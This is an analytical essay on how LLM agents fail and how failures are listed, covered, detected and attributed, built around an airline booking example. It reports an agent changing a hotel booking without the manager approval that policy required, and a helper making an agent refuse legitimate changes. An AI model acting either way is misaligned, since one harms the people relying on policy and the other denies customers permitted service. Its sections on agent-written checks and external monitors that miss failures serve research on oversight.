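A short list of failure modes can cover almost any failure if its categories are broad. FAMA's category of misinterpretation includes both the UTC case and the agent that processes a return instead of an exchange. The first needs a time converter and the second may need a clarifying question, but the category alone doesn't distinguish between them.

A finer failure category can make it clear what to repair. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AssetOpsBench-Live*, report that nearly 10% of failures in their earlier benchmark came from agents not asking clarifying questions. After they changed their agent so that it could ask, its score rose from 59% to 66% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 44% to 61% with Llama 3 405B. A broader label such as "task failure", or even "misalignment between agents", would not have pointed to that change.

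With this much detail, the list keeps growing. The algorithm in *AssetOpsBench-Live* compares each diagnosed failure with the existing list, clusters those that don't match and adds the clusters as new modes. It has no step that merges or removes old modes. If every failure got its own entry, the list would just be a log, and a designer could not use it to prepare for future failures.

One reasonable rule is to split a category when its members need different repairs, and merge two categories when the same repair fixes both. But people often learn which repair works only by trying it. Before the welding researchers switched off parallel calls, incomplete coverage and aggregation looked like separate problems, and a designer might have built a helper for each.

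Another approach is to make a separate list for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, which builds a list from a system's own traces and accepts it only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces that were not used to build it. On the TRAIL benchmark, this list recovered experts' labels better than the benchmark's own handmade categories did. This is good evidence that system-specific lists can describe failures better, though they may need rebuilding whenever the system changes.

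### Estimating how much a list misses

No list can contain a count of what is missing from it, but the rare entries give a clue. Suppose the airline diagnoses 200 failures and assigns each to a type, and 12 of the types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new type is

types seen exactly once / number of observations = 12 / 200 = 6%

The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians have similarly used rare observations to study animal species nobody had caught yet and words missing from Shakespeare's known works.

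It works because exactly 12 of the 200 failures are of a type that occurs in none of the other 199. Each of those 12, or 6% of the failures, would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others.

The algebra is short. If type j makes up a share p_j of all failures, the chance that n independent failures include none of that type is (1 − p_j)^n. Adding over all types gives:

- expected chance that the next failure is of a new type: Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n
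- expected value of the estimate: Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1)

The second sum is larger by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 failures, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

A single estimate can be much further off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n failures. With 200 failures, the typical error in that case is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 1% or 12%. A guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) holds for any distribution, but at 95% confidence it only places the true chance within about 36 points of the estimate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) finds that estimates based on types seen once vary more when the data have a long tail of rare types, as lists of failures probably do.

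The 6% also doesn't measure how many types are missing or how much damage they would do. It could come from one fairly common type or a hundred very rare ones.

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the airline divides its failures, even when the agent stays the same. Merging all the types into four broad categories, each with dozens of cases, would reduce the estimate to zero, because no category would occur exactly once. It would rise to 100% if every failure were described in such detail that no two matched. The formula also gives zero for the six new modes in *AssetOpsBench*, since the smallest has 27 descriptions, but this mostly reflects a method that allowed no more than seven clusters. Such an estimate is useful only if failures with the same label also need the same repair.

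Researchers have applied the idea to AI, but nobody seems to have published a Good-Turing estimate for a list of agent failure modes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of a machine-learning system's deployment falls in conditions with too little data. Its types are operating conditions, and its designers must also choose how finely to divide them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* use facts that occur only once in the training data to analyse how often a model will make facts up.

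### Why the estimate breaks down in deployment

The method assumes that failures are drawn independently from one fixed population and that labelers always give the same type of failure the same name. None of these assumptions holds for an airline's failures.

Failures are not independent, because one cause can produce many at once. Suppose 200 customers get wrong flights on the morning after the migration, and the airline diagnoses every case. It now has 400 failures but still 12 types that occur once, so the estimate drops from 6% to 3%, even though the airline has learned nothing about its other rare failures. Several modes often occur together in one run, which causes a similar problem.

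The environment isn't stable either. The UTC failure could not happen before the migration, so no sample of earlier failures, however large, could have contained any hint of it. MAST gives a rough idea of how much a change of setting can matter. With 14 modes and more than 200 traces, at most 14 modes could have occurred only once, so the estimate could not have been much above 7%. In the industrial runs, GPT-4.1 reported something outside the list in 40% of trajectories. Some of those reports probably described old modes in new words, but the gap is large. Changing the model can have a similar effect, since *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that different models fail in characteristically different ways.

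Fixing known types of failure also raises the share of failures that are of unknown types. Suppose 6% of the airline agent's failures are of unknown types, and engineers eliminate known types that make up 80% of all failures. The unknown types then account for 6 of every 20 remaining failures, or 30%. The agent fails far less often than before, but when it does fail, the failure is much more likely to be one that no helper covers.

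Even specialists label failures inconsistently. *MAESTRO* reports that model judges given the same inputs and definitions disagreed about the detailed causes of failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes MAST's mode 2.4 as agents' states drifting apart, while *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists mode 2.4 as withholding information. If two analysts give one rare type different names, the airline counts two types seen once instead of one type seen twice. If they give two rare types the same name, the airline misses both.

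The sample also contains only failures that somebody noticed. Until the customer on flight A complains, her case is not among the 200, and neither are those of other passengers with the same problem.

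## What it means for a pool to cover failures

A pool's coverage is the share of a system's failures, weighted by how often they occur, that some subset of its helpers would repair. If 100 conversations fail and the best choice of helpers for each would have rescued 70, coverage is 70%. An airline could have a complete list of its agent's failures and still not know its pool's coverage, because it also needs to know which failures the helpers can repair.

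The full definition uses probabilities, because the same task can succeed in one run and fail in the next. For each task x, let

- w(x) be the task's share of all requests;
- p_0(x) be the agent's chance of success without helpers;
- p*(x) be its chance of success with the best subset of the pool for that task, which may be no helpers at all.

Then

coverage = Σ w(x) [p*(x) − p_0(x)] / Σ w(x) [1 − p_0(x)]

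The denominator is the agent's failure rate without helpers, and the numerator is the largest part of that rate that the pool could remove.

The definition uses subsets because some helpers work only in combination. IRMA's constraints and tool agents, for example, seemed to need its memory module. Coverage also depends on the model and the environment. The airline's coverage fell the night its booking system switched to UTC, even though nobody had changed the helpers.

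Measuring coverage takes many runs, because a lucky run can look like a repair. Suppose an agent solves a task one time in five, regardless of which helpers it has. A pool of four helpers has 15 non-empty subsets. A researcher who tries each subset once has a 96% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8^15), and may wrongly conclude that the pool covers the task.

Real agents' results can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 customer-service and office-support tasks in their new benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench. Without any helpers, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its runs but solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once. A fair measurement therefore has to test each subset of the pool several times and compare the averages.

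### Matching, selection and harm

A helper whose description matches a failure doesn't necessarily repair it. The description of a helper that checks decisions matches the UTC case, but the airline's verifier would approve flight A. FAMA's mitigation agent chooses helpers from their descriptions, so its recommendations show only which helpers look relevant. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, a benchmark for models that build agents, is based on the same premise that a developer must run a design to find out whether it works.

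Coverage also assumes that the orchestrator always picks the best helpers. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection separately from the options available by having several routers choose one of four ways to handle a task: call a tool, run code, split the task up or just reason about it. In 16 of the 26 test cases, surface signals such as keywords and flags pointed to the right choice. In the other ten, these signals were missing or misleading, although the task description made the right choice clear.

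| Router | All 26 cases | Helpful signals (16) | Misleading or missing signals (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same choice | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| Keywords and flags | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| Simple comparison of the description's wording | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the routers had the same four options, so the differences come entirely from selection. The test is small, and Chen and colleagues wrote the misleading cases to defeat keyword matching, so 0% is a worst case. Still, a pool with good coverage helps little if the orchestrator selects from it using the wrong signals.

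Finally, a helper can break tasks that the agent already handles well. A rule extractor might list a restriction that doesn't apply and cause the agent to refuse a legitimate change. Coverage doesn't include these failures, because the best subset of helpers for a task that already succeeds is usually none.

### Calculating the net gain

Four quantities determine how much a pool improves an agent's success rate:

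- f, the failure rate without helpers;
- c, the pool's coverage;
- s, selection accuracy: the share of coverable failures for which the orchestrator picks helpers that work;
- h, the harm rate: the share of previously successful tasks that now fail.

The system repairs f × c × s of all tasks. It breaks a share h of the tasks that used to succeed, which make up 1 − f of the total. Therefore

net gain = f × c × s − (1 − f) × h

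Suppose the failure rate is 40%, coverage 70%, selection accuracy 80% and the harm rate 5%. Out of 1,000 conversations, 400 fail without helpers. The pool could repair 280 of these, and the orchestrator picks the right helpers for 224. Of the 600 conversations that used to succeed, 30 now fail. Successes therefore rise by 194, from 600 to 794, a net gain of 19.4 percentage points.

With perfect selection, the system would repair 28 points of failures and break nothing, because it would never run a helper where it does harm. The pool cannot repair the other 12 points. In this example, better selection would add at most 5.6 points and eliminating harm another 3, so the designers would eventually have to improve the pool or the model.

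The same helpers can make a strong agent worse. If the failure rate is only 5% and the other figures stay the same, the system repairs 28 conversations in 1,000 and breaks about 48, so the success rate falls by about two points. To break even, the harm rate would have to be below 3%, compared with 37% when the failure rate is 40%. This may partly explain why additions that help weak models often do little for strong ones.

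An overall score doesn't reveal these quantities. FAMA raised its smallest model's airline score from 32.0% under ReAct to 37.6%. It could have repaired 8% of the failures and broken nothing, or repaired 20% of them and broken a quarter of the successes. In the second case, a more selective orchestrator could improve the system a great deal. A developer can tell these cases apart by comparing results task by task over repeated runs. To find the coverage, the developer would also have to try the other subsets.

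### The limit on any selector

The computer scientist John Rice described the general form of this problem in 1976. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as building a selector that assigns an algorithm to each problem instance so that overall performance is as good as possible, given a set of instances, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. For a pool of helpers, each request is an instance and each subset of the pool counts as one algorithm.

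Researchers in this field compare selectors with two reference points. The *virtual best solver* is an imaginary selector that always makes the best available choice. No real selector can beat it, because every selector chooses from the same set. In the example above, it would succeed in 88% of conversations. The *single best solver* is the algorithm that does best when used for every case, such as one fixed set of helpers for all customers.

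Suppose the best fixed set gave the airline a success rate of 76%. Choosing helpers for each request could then add at most 12 points. Kerschke and colleagues report that leading selectors for combinatorial problems, such as scheduling, close between 25% and 96% of the equivalent gap. Closing the same share would give the airline a success rate between 79% and 87.5%. There is no particular reason, however, to expect the same range for language-model helpers.

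The gap is large only if different requests need different helpers. FAMA's results give little sign of this, since its final sets were nearly identical. Each set also applies to a whole domain. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) recounts that Rice had already considered this simpler version of the problem, in which each class of problems gets one algorithm. Because FAMA selects helpers by domain, its scores can't show how much selecting them for each request would add.

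A selector also needs features of the request that are easy to compute and help predict which algorithm will work. Nothing in the request from the customer who wanted to leave Los Angeles after five distinguished her from customers whose bookings had gone well the day before. An orchestrator would have had no reason to pick a time converter, even if its pool had one.

A system can avoid selecting an algorithm by running all of them in parallel and stopping when one solves the problem. Kerschke and colleagues note that this comes very close to the virtual best solver in elapsed time but uses more computing. It works when a program can check whether an answer is correct, as it often can in combinatorial problems. The airline could run its agent with every subset of helpers on copies of the booking system, but it would still have to decide which of the resulting tickets was right.

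The 2012 survey also cites Guo's proof that algorithm selection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can solve every version of it. This matters little for a small pool and a fixed set of test tasks, since a developer can try every subset of the pool.

Adding a helper never lowers the virtual best solver's score, because a perfect selector can ignore the new helper. But it can lower the real system's score, because the orchestrator may choose the new helper when it shouldn't.

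### The argument against fixed pools

The case that a fixed pool will leave some failures unrepaired has three premises:

1. Each helper repairs failures with certain causes only.
2. New causes keep appearing after the designers have built the pool.
3. No general mechanism catches the failures that the helpers miss.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows, but as stated it is weak because a single uncovered failure would make it true. The size of the uncovered part matters more in practice. It equals f × (1 − c) by the formula above, so either a better model or a more general set of helpers could make it small.

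### Helpers that work on several causes

The first premise is too strong. A memory module helps whether the agent forgot the customer's requests because of a long policy, a cluttered tool output or a digression in the conversation. Its designers don't need to know which of these happened, or to have anticipated them all. Similarly, a verifier can catch any mistake visible in the material it reads.

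General helpers may still need adjusting to the domain. Saeidi and colleagues found that the best memory length depended more on the domain than on the model, and was six requests in Retail and two in Airline.

A more basic limit is the information the helpers receive. FAMA's helpers rearrange, shorten or check text the system already has. In the UTC case, nothing in that text shows that the times have changed their meaning. A verifier with access to the airline's published timetable could find that flight A leaves at 10:15, even if nobody had considered a change of time zone. So a helper can repair failures whose causes its designers never named, provided it has the right information.

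### Where current models stand

A stronger model can remove whole classes of failure without any helper. Whether helpers are still needed depends on how well the best models now perform.

ThinkingBox-Bench has tasks in retail, travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A task counts as solved only if the databases end up in the right state with no unwanted changes, and 30 tasks also have requirements for the final message. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and GPT-5.4 was close behind at 65.4%. The share of tasks Opus 5 solved in all 20 runs was lower, at 47.5%. The results don't include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current scores may be higher.

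Li and colleagues also sorted each model's failed runs into four classes. Multiplying these shares by the model's failure rate gives each class as a percentage of all runs:

| Model | Success | Tool use | Necessary change never made | Incomplete answer to the user | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 32.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 31.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
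| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 40.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 36.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3 | 39.6 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1 | 53.0 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| o3-pro | 19.3 | 54.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 22.4 |

Some classes of failure have nearly vanished. o3-pro made a database change that didn't meet the task's requirements in 22.4% of its runs, compared with 0.7% for Opus 5. Incomplete answers fell from 6.9% of runs with Opus 4.6 to 0.3% with Opus 5. A company that built a helper for either problem might now be paying for text its agent doesn't need.

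Tool use is the exception, with failures in about a third of Opus 5's runs. The class is very broad, including errors the agent didn't recover from, searches that found nothing, actions whose preconditions weren't met, and runs where the agent continued as if a failed action had succeeded. These probably need several different repairs. Li and colleagues assigned each run to one dominant class from visible evidence such as error messages, and they describe the classes as diagnostics, not causes, so some failures classed as tool use could have other causes.

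Newer models don't always do better, either. GPT-6 Astra scored seven points below GPT-5.4, mainly because it had more failures in the tool-use class.

Results on older benchmarks show how quickly known failures can disappear. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. On ThinkingBox-Bench, the same model succeeded in 32.1% of its runs, and in only 8.3% of those on car insurance. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including difficulty, but a near-perfect score with one company's tools and rules is clearly a poor guide to performance with another's. This supports the second premise, since new settings bring new failures even for a model that has nearly eliminated the old ones.

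Even so, upgrading the model can work about as well as adding helpers in a given setting. On Sierra's banking tasks, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% on its own by May 2026, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). That is close to the 40% that GPT-5.2 had scored two months earlier when given the right documents.

No upgrade of this kind would have given the airline's agent information about the switch to UTC. A stronger model might detect a problem if a flight appeared to arrive before it left, or if a known morning flight was listed as departing in the evening. Without such a clue, it would have the same wrong information as a weaker model.

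### Recovering from planted faults

The third premise is about what happens when no specialist fits the failure. The obvious fallback is a generic recovery method such as retrying, and OrchestraBench tested how well such methods work.

Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each step used the previous result. They planted one of five types of fault by changing the prompt at one step, then checked whether the final answer was correct. They describe the fault types as failure modes from MAST, although names such as "context pollution" are not among its 14 modes. They used three policies: a fixed route, a route chosen by simple rules, and automatic retries.

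The experiment had 150 runs, 30 for each type of fault, with results pooled over the three policies. Another 150 runs presented the same calculations as a loan application that passed through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. The final answer was correct in these shares of runs:

| Planted fault | Arithmetic | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% |
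| Context pollution | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs from sub-agents | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues think the business roles helped the model interpret ambiguous instructions, but the rise from 30% to 40% is only three runs and could easily be chance. The drop for tool errors, from 30 successful runs to 21, is less likely to be chance.

A repeat of the arithmetic version used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, with 150 runs for each model. All three recovered from every tool error but never from context pollution or premature action. Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs. Retrying didn't help with the three hardest faults because they were still in the prompt on the next attempt.

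In a further test with 180 runs, a model acting as router had permission to fix anything that looked wrong. When it also received the correct result of the previous step, it recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool errors. Without that result, it recovered from 8%, no more than the basic policies did. This indicates that the model had been missing a trustworthy result to compare with, without which it rarely detected faults it could otherwise repair. For the UTC case, this suggests that asking a model to look for mistakes would achieve little unless it also had a reliable source of departure times.

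### What planted faults can show about natural ones

Researchers know the cause of a planted fault, so they can tell whether a method repairs that cause, whereas they usually have to infer the cause of a natural failure from the trajectory. Planted faults are therefore good evidence about which repairs are possible, and the comparison with and without the correct result is clean.

Experiments with planted faults don't show how often each fault occurs. Chen and colleagues used 30 runs of each fault type, whereas coverage weights failures by frequency. The five success rates for the arithmetic version average 26%, but that figure would have been different if they had planted more tool errors. Researchers also have to think of a fault before they can plant it, so an experiment like this can't include failures that nobody has foreseen.

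The planted faults may also be easier or harder to recover from than natural ones. When the tool failed, Claude did the arithmetic by hand. An airline's agent can't issue a ticket by hand, so complete recovery from tool errors is too optimistic an estimate for most real tools. The zero recovery rates for the three hardest faults may be too pessimistic. A planted prompt can leave the model with no way to discover the correct value, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted value in their chain always spoils the final answer. A natural mistake may leave clues, such as a receipt total that doesn't match the items.

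Recovering well from injected tool errors doesn't guarantee that an agent uses tools well. In Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the eight highest-ranked agents scored 0.97 to 1.00 for keeping their accuracy when testers injected faults, where 1 means no loss. In ThinkingBox-Bench, tool use was by far the largest class of natural failures. The results don't contradict each other, because that class includes much more than broken tools.

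Chen and colleagues also used one model to play every role, so the experiment doesn't show how separate agents would recover. I expect the contrast between faults with and without error messages to hold beyond this experiment, because Suresh Babu and Agrawal also found that wrong but plausible tool outputs were hard to catch without a verifier that knew the right result.

### Training and hand-built helpers

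Training, another general remedy, can remove a failure without any helper. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. The policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful runs, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. The training used tasks outside the benchmark, yet the number of benchmark tasks it solved in every run rose from 38 to 107.

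This is good evidence against a strict reading of the third premise, because the training improved performance on tasks the model had never practised. But the trained model's average success rate was still only 60.8%, up from 51.7%. Each training task also needed a simulated business and a program to check the result. To train the airline's agent to handle the switch to UTC, someone would first have to think of and build a simulated booking system whose fields change meaning.

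People can also extend a pool by hand, as FAMA allows. Such a pool is fixed only between updates, but an uncovered failure continues until people notice it, find its cause, and build and approve a helper. If the switch to UTC affects 40 bookings a day and the airline takes a week to notice, 280 customers will have the wrong ticket before a programmer starts work.

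## Noticing and diagnosing a failure nobody listed

Before an airline can build a helper for an unlisted failure, it has to notice that something is failing, find the cause, and recognise which other failures share that cause. In the UTC case, the airline could complete either of the first two steps and still fail at the next.

Suppose that in the week after the migration, customers reverse twice as many flight changes as usual. The airline now knows that its agent is failing, but it can infer little from the increase about the cause or what to build.

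An engineer then looks at the case of the customer on flight A, compares the booking system's 18:15 with the published timetable's 10:15, and finds that the field holds UTC. She adds a conversion to the code that handles flight changes. Another customer has complained that the agent told him there were no flights on Friday morning. He never bought a ticket, so his complaint looks like a different problem. If nobody connects the two cases, the agent will keep misinforming people who only ask about flights.

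### Checks that agents write for their own programs

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well AI systems notice new failures. Agents wrote programs, ran them, studied the mistakes and revised the code until the programs scored well. Each program then ran without a language model reading its steps, so the agent would return only if an alarm went off.

The five domains include two arcade games, Seaquest (in which a submarine rescues divers) and Kangaroo, and a survival game, Craftax. In the fourth, service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers to keep a simulated service within its targets. In the fifth, AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated apps. Most results are for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol.

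Some programs also contained runtime checks. The agent had instructions to write down what each rule relied on, such as the cost of an action, and to add a check that ran at every step. In AppWorld, a single contradiction of a check triggered an alarm for the episode. Elsewhere, an alarm required at least three contradictions of the same check, and more contradictions than confirmations.

The test then went as follows:

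1. Cao and colleagues froze the program and measured its score over ten episodes.
2. They changed one regularity of the environment, such as what an action does or what a field in a response means. Separate Codex sessions that had never seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes.
3. They ran the program for ten more episodes. If it kept less than half of its score, they counted a failure.
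4. They counted the failure as missed if the checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.
5. They called the agent back, whether or not there had been an alarm, and did not tell it what had changed. A repair counted if the revised program reached at least half of the original score.

Codex's checks missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest and 55% in Kangaroo, the two arcade games. They missed 64% in service autoscaling and 89% in AppWorld, but caught all eight in Craftax.

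These percentages are less certain than the number of failures suggests, because a few changes caused most of the failures. Five of the 25 changes in Seaquest produced 187 of its 295 failures, counting programs with and without checks. When Cao and colleagues allowed for this, only AppWorld's 95% interval lay entirely above 50%. The Craftax result is also weak evidence that the checks are good, since the same checks raised alarms for 32% of the changes that did no serious harm.

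One missed failure shows how a correct check can be useless. A Seaquest program steered towards divers and checked that reaching one added a diver to the number on board. After a change made divers swim away from the submarine, it never reached one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and none of the ten episodes raised an alarm.

### Repair once somebody calls the agent

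Codex could repair 69 of the 77 failures that its programs had not reported in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks and so could not raise an alarm. On average, Seaquest programs went from 5% to 81% of their original performance. But three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures in this part of the Seaquest study, so the repairs there cover only a few kinds of problem.

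When Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled recordings, it also identified a change in all 120 failing Seaquest episodes and all 24 failing AppWorld days, and in none of the unchanged episodes or days.

Weaker models struggled with both detection and repair. In service autoscaling, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B missed most failures and rarely fixed failures when called, so better detection would have helped them little.

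### Monitors outside the program

Cao and colleagues also ran two monitors outside the agents' programs. One, the outcome rule, raises an alarm when successes, such as rescues, fall below half of the program's usual number. The other, the general monitor, learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes, then raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of failures missed. The second is the share of harmless changes that set off the alarm even though the program kept working.

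| Domain (failures) | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (168) | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo (22) | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Service autoscaling (25) | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |
| AppWorld (28) | 89% / 0% | not available | 61% / 40% |
| Craftax (8) | 0% / 32% | 25% / 7% | 0% / 100% |

The general monitor detects changes whether or not they do any damage. In Craftax it also raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed. The outcome rule is far simpler and usually better. It works for fleeing divers, swapped controls or anything else that stops the rescues, because nobody needs to have anticipated the cause.

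To notice an unlisted failure, a system needs information about outcomes that does not depend on a list of known failures. An airline, for example, could count reversed flight changes, missed flights and complaints. Some of this information will arrive late, because some customers will not notice a mistake until the day they travel.

Late detection hurts performance. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4 and the program failed. Without any repair, Seaquest programs achieved 35% of their normal ten-day results. They achieved 46% when their own checks triggered the repair, 81% when the general monitor did, and 86% when repair was called on the day of the change. A perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point to the result with the original checks. Part of the gap arose because the replay allowed one repair session, which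 a false alarm before day 4 used up.

False alarms also waste effort, but a system can tolerate many of them if investigating each one takes little work. In service autoscaling, with harmless changes included, the general monitor remained better than the program's own checks until one repair session took the equivalent of 3.7 days of normal work.

A language model asked to watch the system often raised false alarms. GLM-5.2 read daily summaries from service autoscaling, and in 57% of the failing deployments it reported a change before one had happened.

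### What the agents' checks left out

The checks missed so much mainly because they examined too little. Cao and colleagues left the Seaquest programs unchanged and added 32 randomly chosen statistics to their checks, each with its normal range. Misses fell from 52% to 4%. In the UTC case, a monitor that tracked departure hours might have flagged flights that suddenly seemed to leave at 2:30 a.m., but it might also have raised a false alarm at every new summer timetable.

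Codex wrote much better checks after Cao and colleagues added one paragraph to its instructions. The paragraph explained that the environment might change without notice, that only a failed check could call the agent back, and that needless alarms were wasteful. In Seaquest, misses fell from 69% for new programs written with the standard instructions to 6% for those written with the extra paragraph. All 16 programs written with the extra paragraph checked that the mission was making progress, for example by setting a time limit for the next rescue, while none of the 16 standard programs did. Without these progress checks, misses would have been 70%. False alarms rose slightly, from 6% to 10% of unchanged episodes.

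In AppWorld, the same paragraph cut Codex's misses from 95% to 0%. Three open models given the paragraph still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of their failures. Cao and colleagues had predicted that Codex would also keep missing many failures, so they did not design the paragraph to produce this result. The result is good evidence that a strong model can write useful checks, but only if its developers tell it what the checks are for. Asking only for broad coverage did not work, because the Seaquest monitors it produced raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes, although they missed no failures.

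### When nobody can observe the outcome

AppWorld is harder than the other domains because a program has no way to check whether its report is correct, so there are no successes to count. The changes to its apps also resemble the switch to UTC. One change put the day before the month in the dates an app returned, and another added one to every "like" count in a list. All eight Codex programs in the first AppWorld study failed under both changes. The general monitor missed most AppWorld failures because it did not record formats, identities or nested data.

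The Codex programs with the extra paragraph fetched the same information in different ways and compared the results. For example, they checked that entries in a list matched the detailed records, or that a filtered search returned the same items as filtering the full list. These checks caught all 122 failures, though only eight different changes had caused them. Several of the changes affected only lists, so the detailed records were still correct.

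The airline could do the same with flight A. If the tool that fetches existing bookings still returns local time, the times from the two tools will differ by eight hours. If the migration changed both tools, they will return the same wrong time, and the airline will need a separate source, such as the published timetable.

There is a mathematical limit on what any monitor can do with poor evidence. Let P_0 be the distribution of what the monitor sees when the system is healthy, and P_1 the distribution when it is failing. Then

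detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P_1, P_0)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no monitor can detect more than 35% of failures. With a distance of 0, a monitor is as likely to raise an alarm on a healthy run as on a failing one. Adding another source of data can raise this limit because it changes the distributions, but using a better model cannot.

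Judging success from the conversation alone is hard in practice. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested several monitors on 660 τ-bench runs by a small Llama model, which failed 596 of them. They measured the chance that a monitor would rank a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A Mistral model that read the conversations scored 0.433. A monitor that compared the agent's internal activations with those from successful runs scored 0.787 overall, but only 0.624 on failures with no tool error.

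Even the better monitor would produce mostly false alarms in a system that rarely fails. If 10 of 1,000 runs failed, it would flag about 105, and only six of those would be real failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first. The monitor would probably not help with the UTC case, because most of the failures in their data were runs where the agent gave up, while an agent that uses a wrong departure time carries on as usual.

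Another option is to check a random sample by hand. If 2% of bookings are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^100). The reviewer must compare the bookings with something other than the booking system, or the wrong ones will look correct.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Once somebody knows that a run failed, the next job is to find out why. Most research on automating this concerns failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and step that caused the failure. The usual target is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

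*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs. Step accuracy at the time was 25.5% on one part and 8.8% on the other.

Models have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and three recent Claude models by giving them transcripts and a simple prompt. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of short transcripts (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of longer ones (29 steps). They named the right agent in 57% to 82% of transcripts. The test used only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

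Specialised methods do somewhat better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, built a benchmark of much longer runs, along with a method called RCTA that checks whether a mistake was already present in earlier instructions. The best results for both methods were:

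| Benchmark | Failures | Average steps | Method | Exact step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | DeFA | 52.7% | 72.3% |
| Who&When Pro (text) | Mostly planted errors in short runs | 7.5 | DeFA | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | RCTA | 24.1% | 51.1% |

The benchmarks differ in more than length, and the methods used different models. Still, a developer should not expect the 80% from short runs with planted errors to carry over to long, natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) compares one model, Qwen3.8-Max, across benchmarks. The model found the exact step in 72% of cases on Who&When Pro, 32% on TraceElephant, and 11% to 12% on the two parts of Who&When.

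The answer keys limit these scores too. On LongRCA Bench, pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. They argue that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that benchmarks with one accepted answer make models look worse than they are.

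Some failures may not have a decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed their 596 failures, they found an action that made success impossible in only 11.1% of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the answer key marked the point where it gave up. On three sets of such runs, a method that always named the last step, without reading anything, was correct 67% to 96% of the time.

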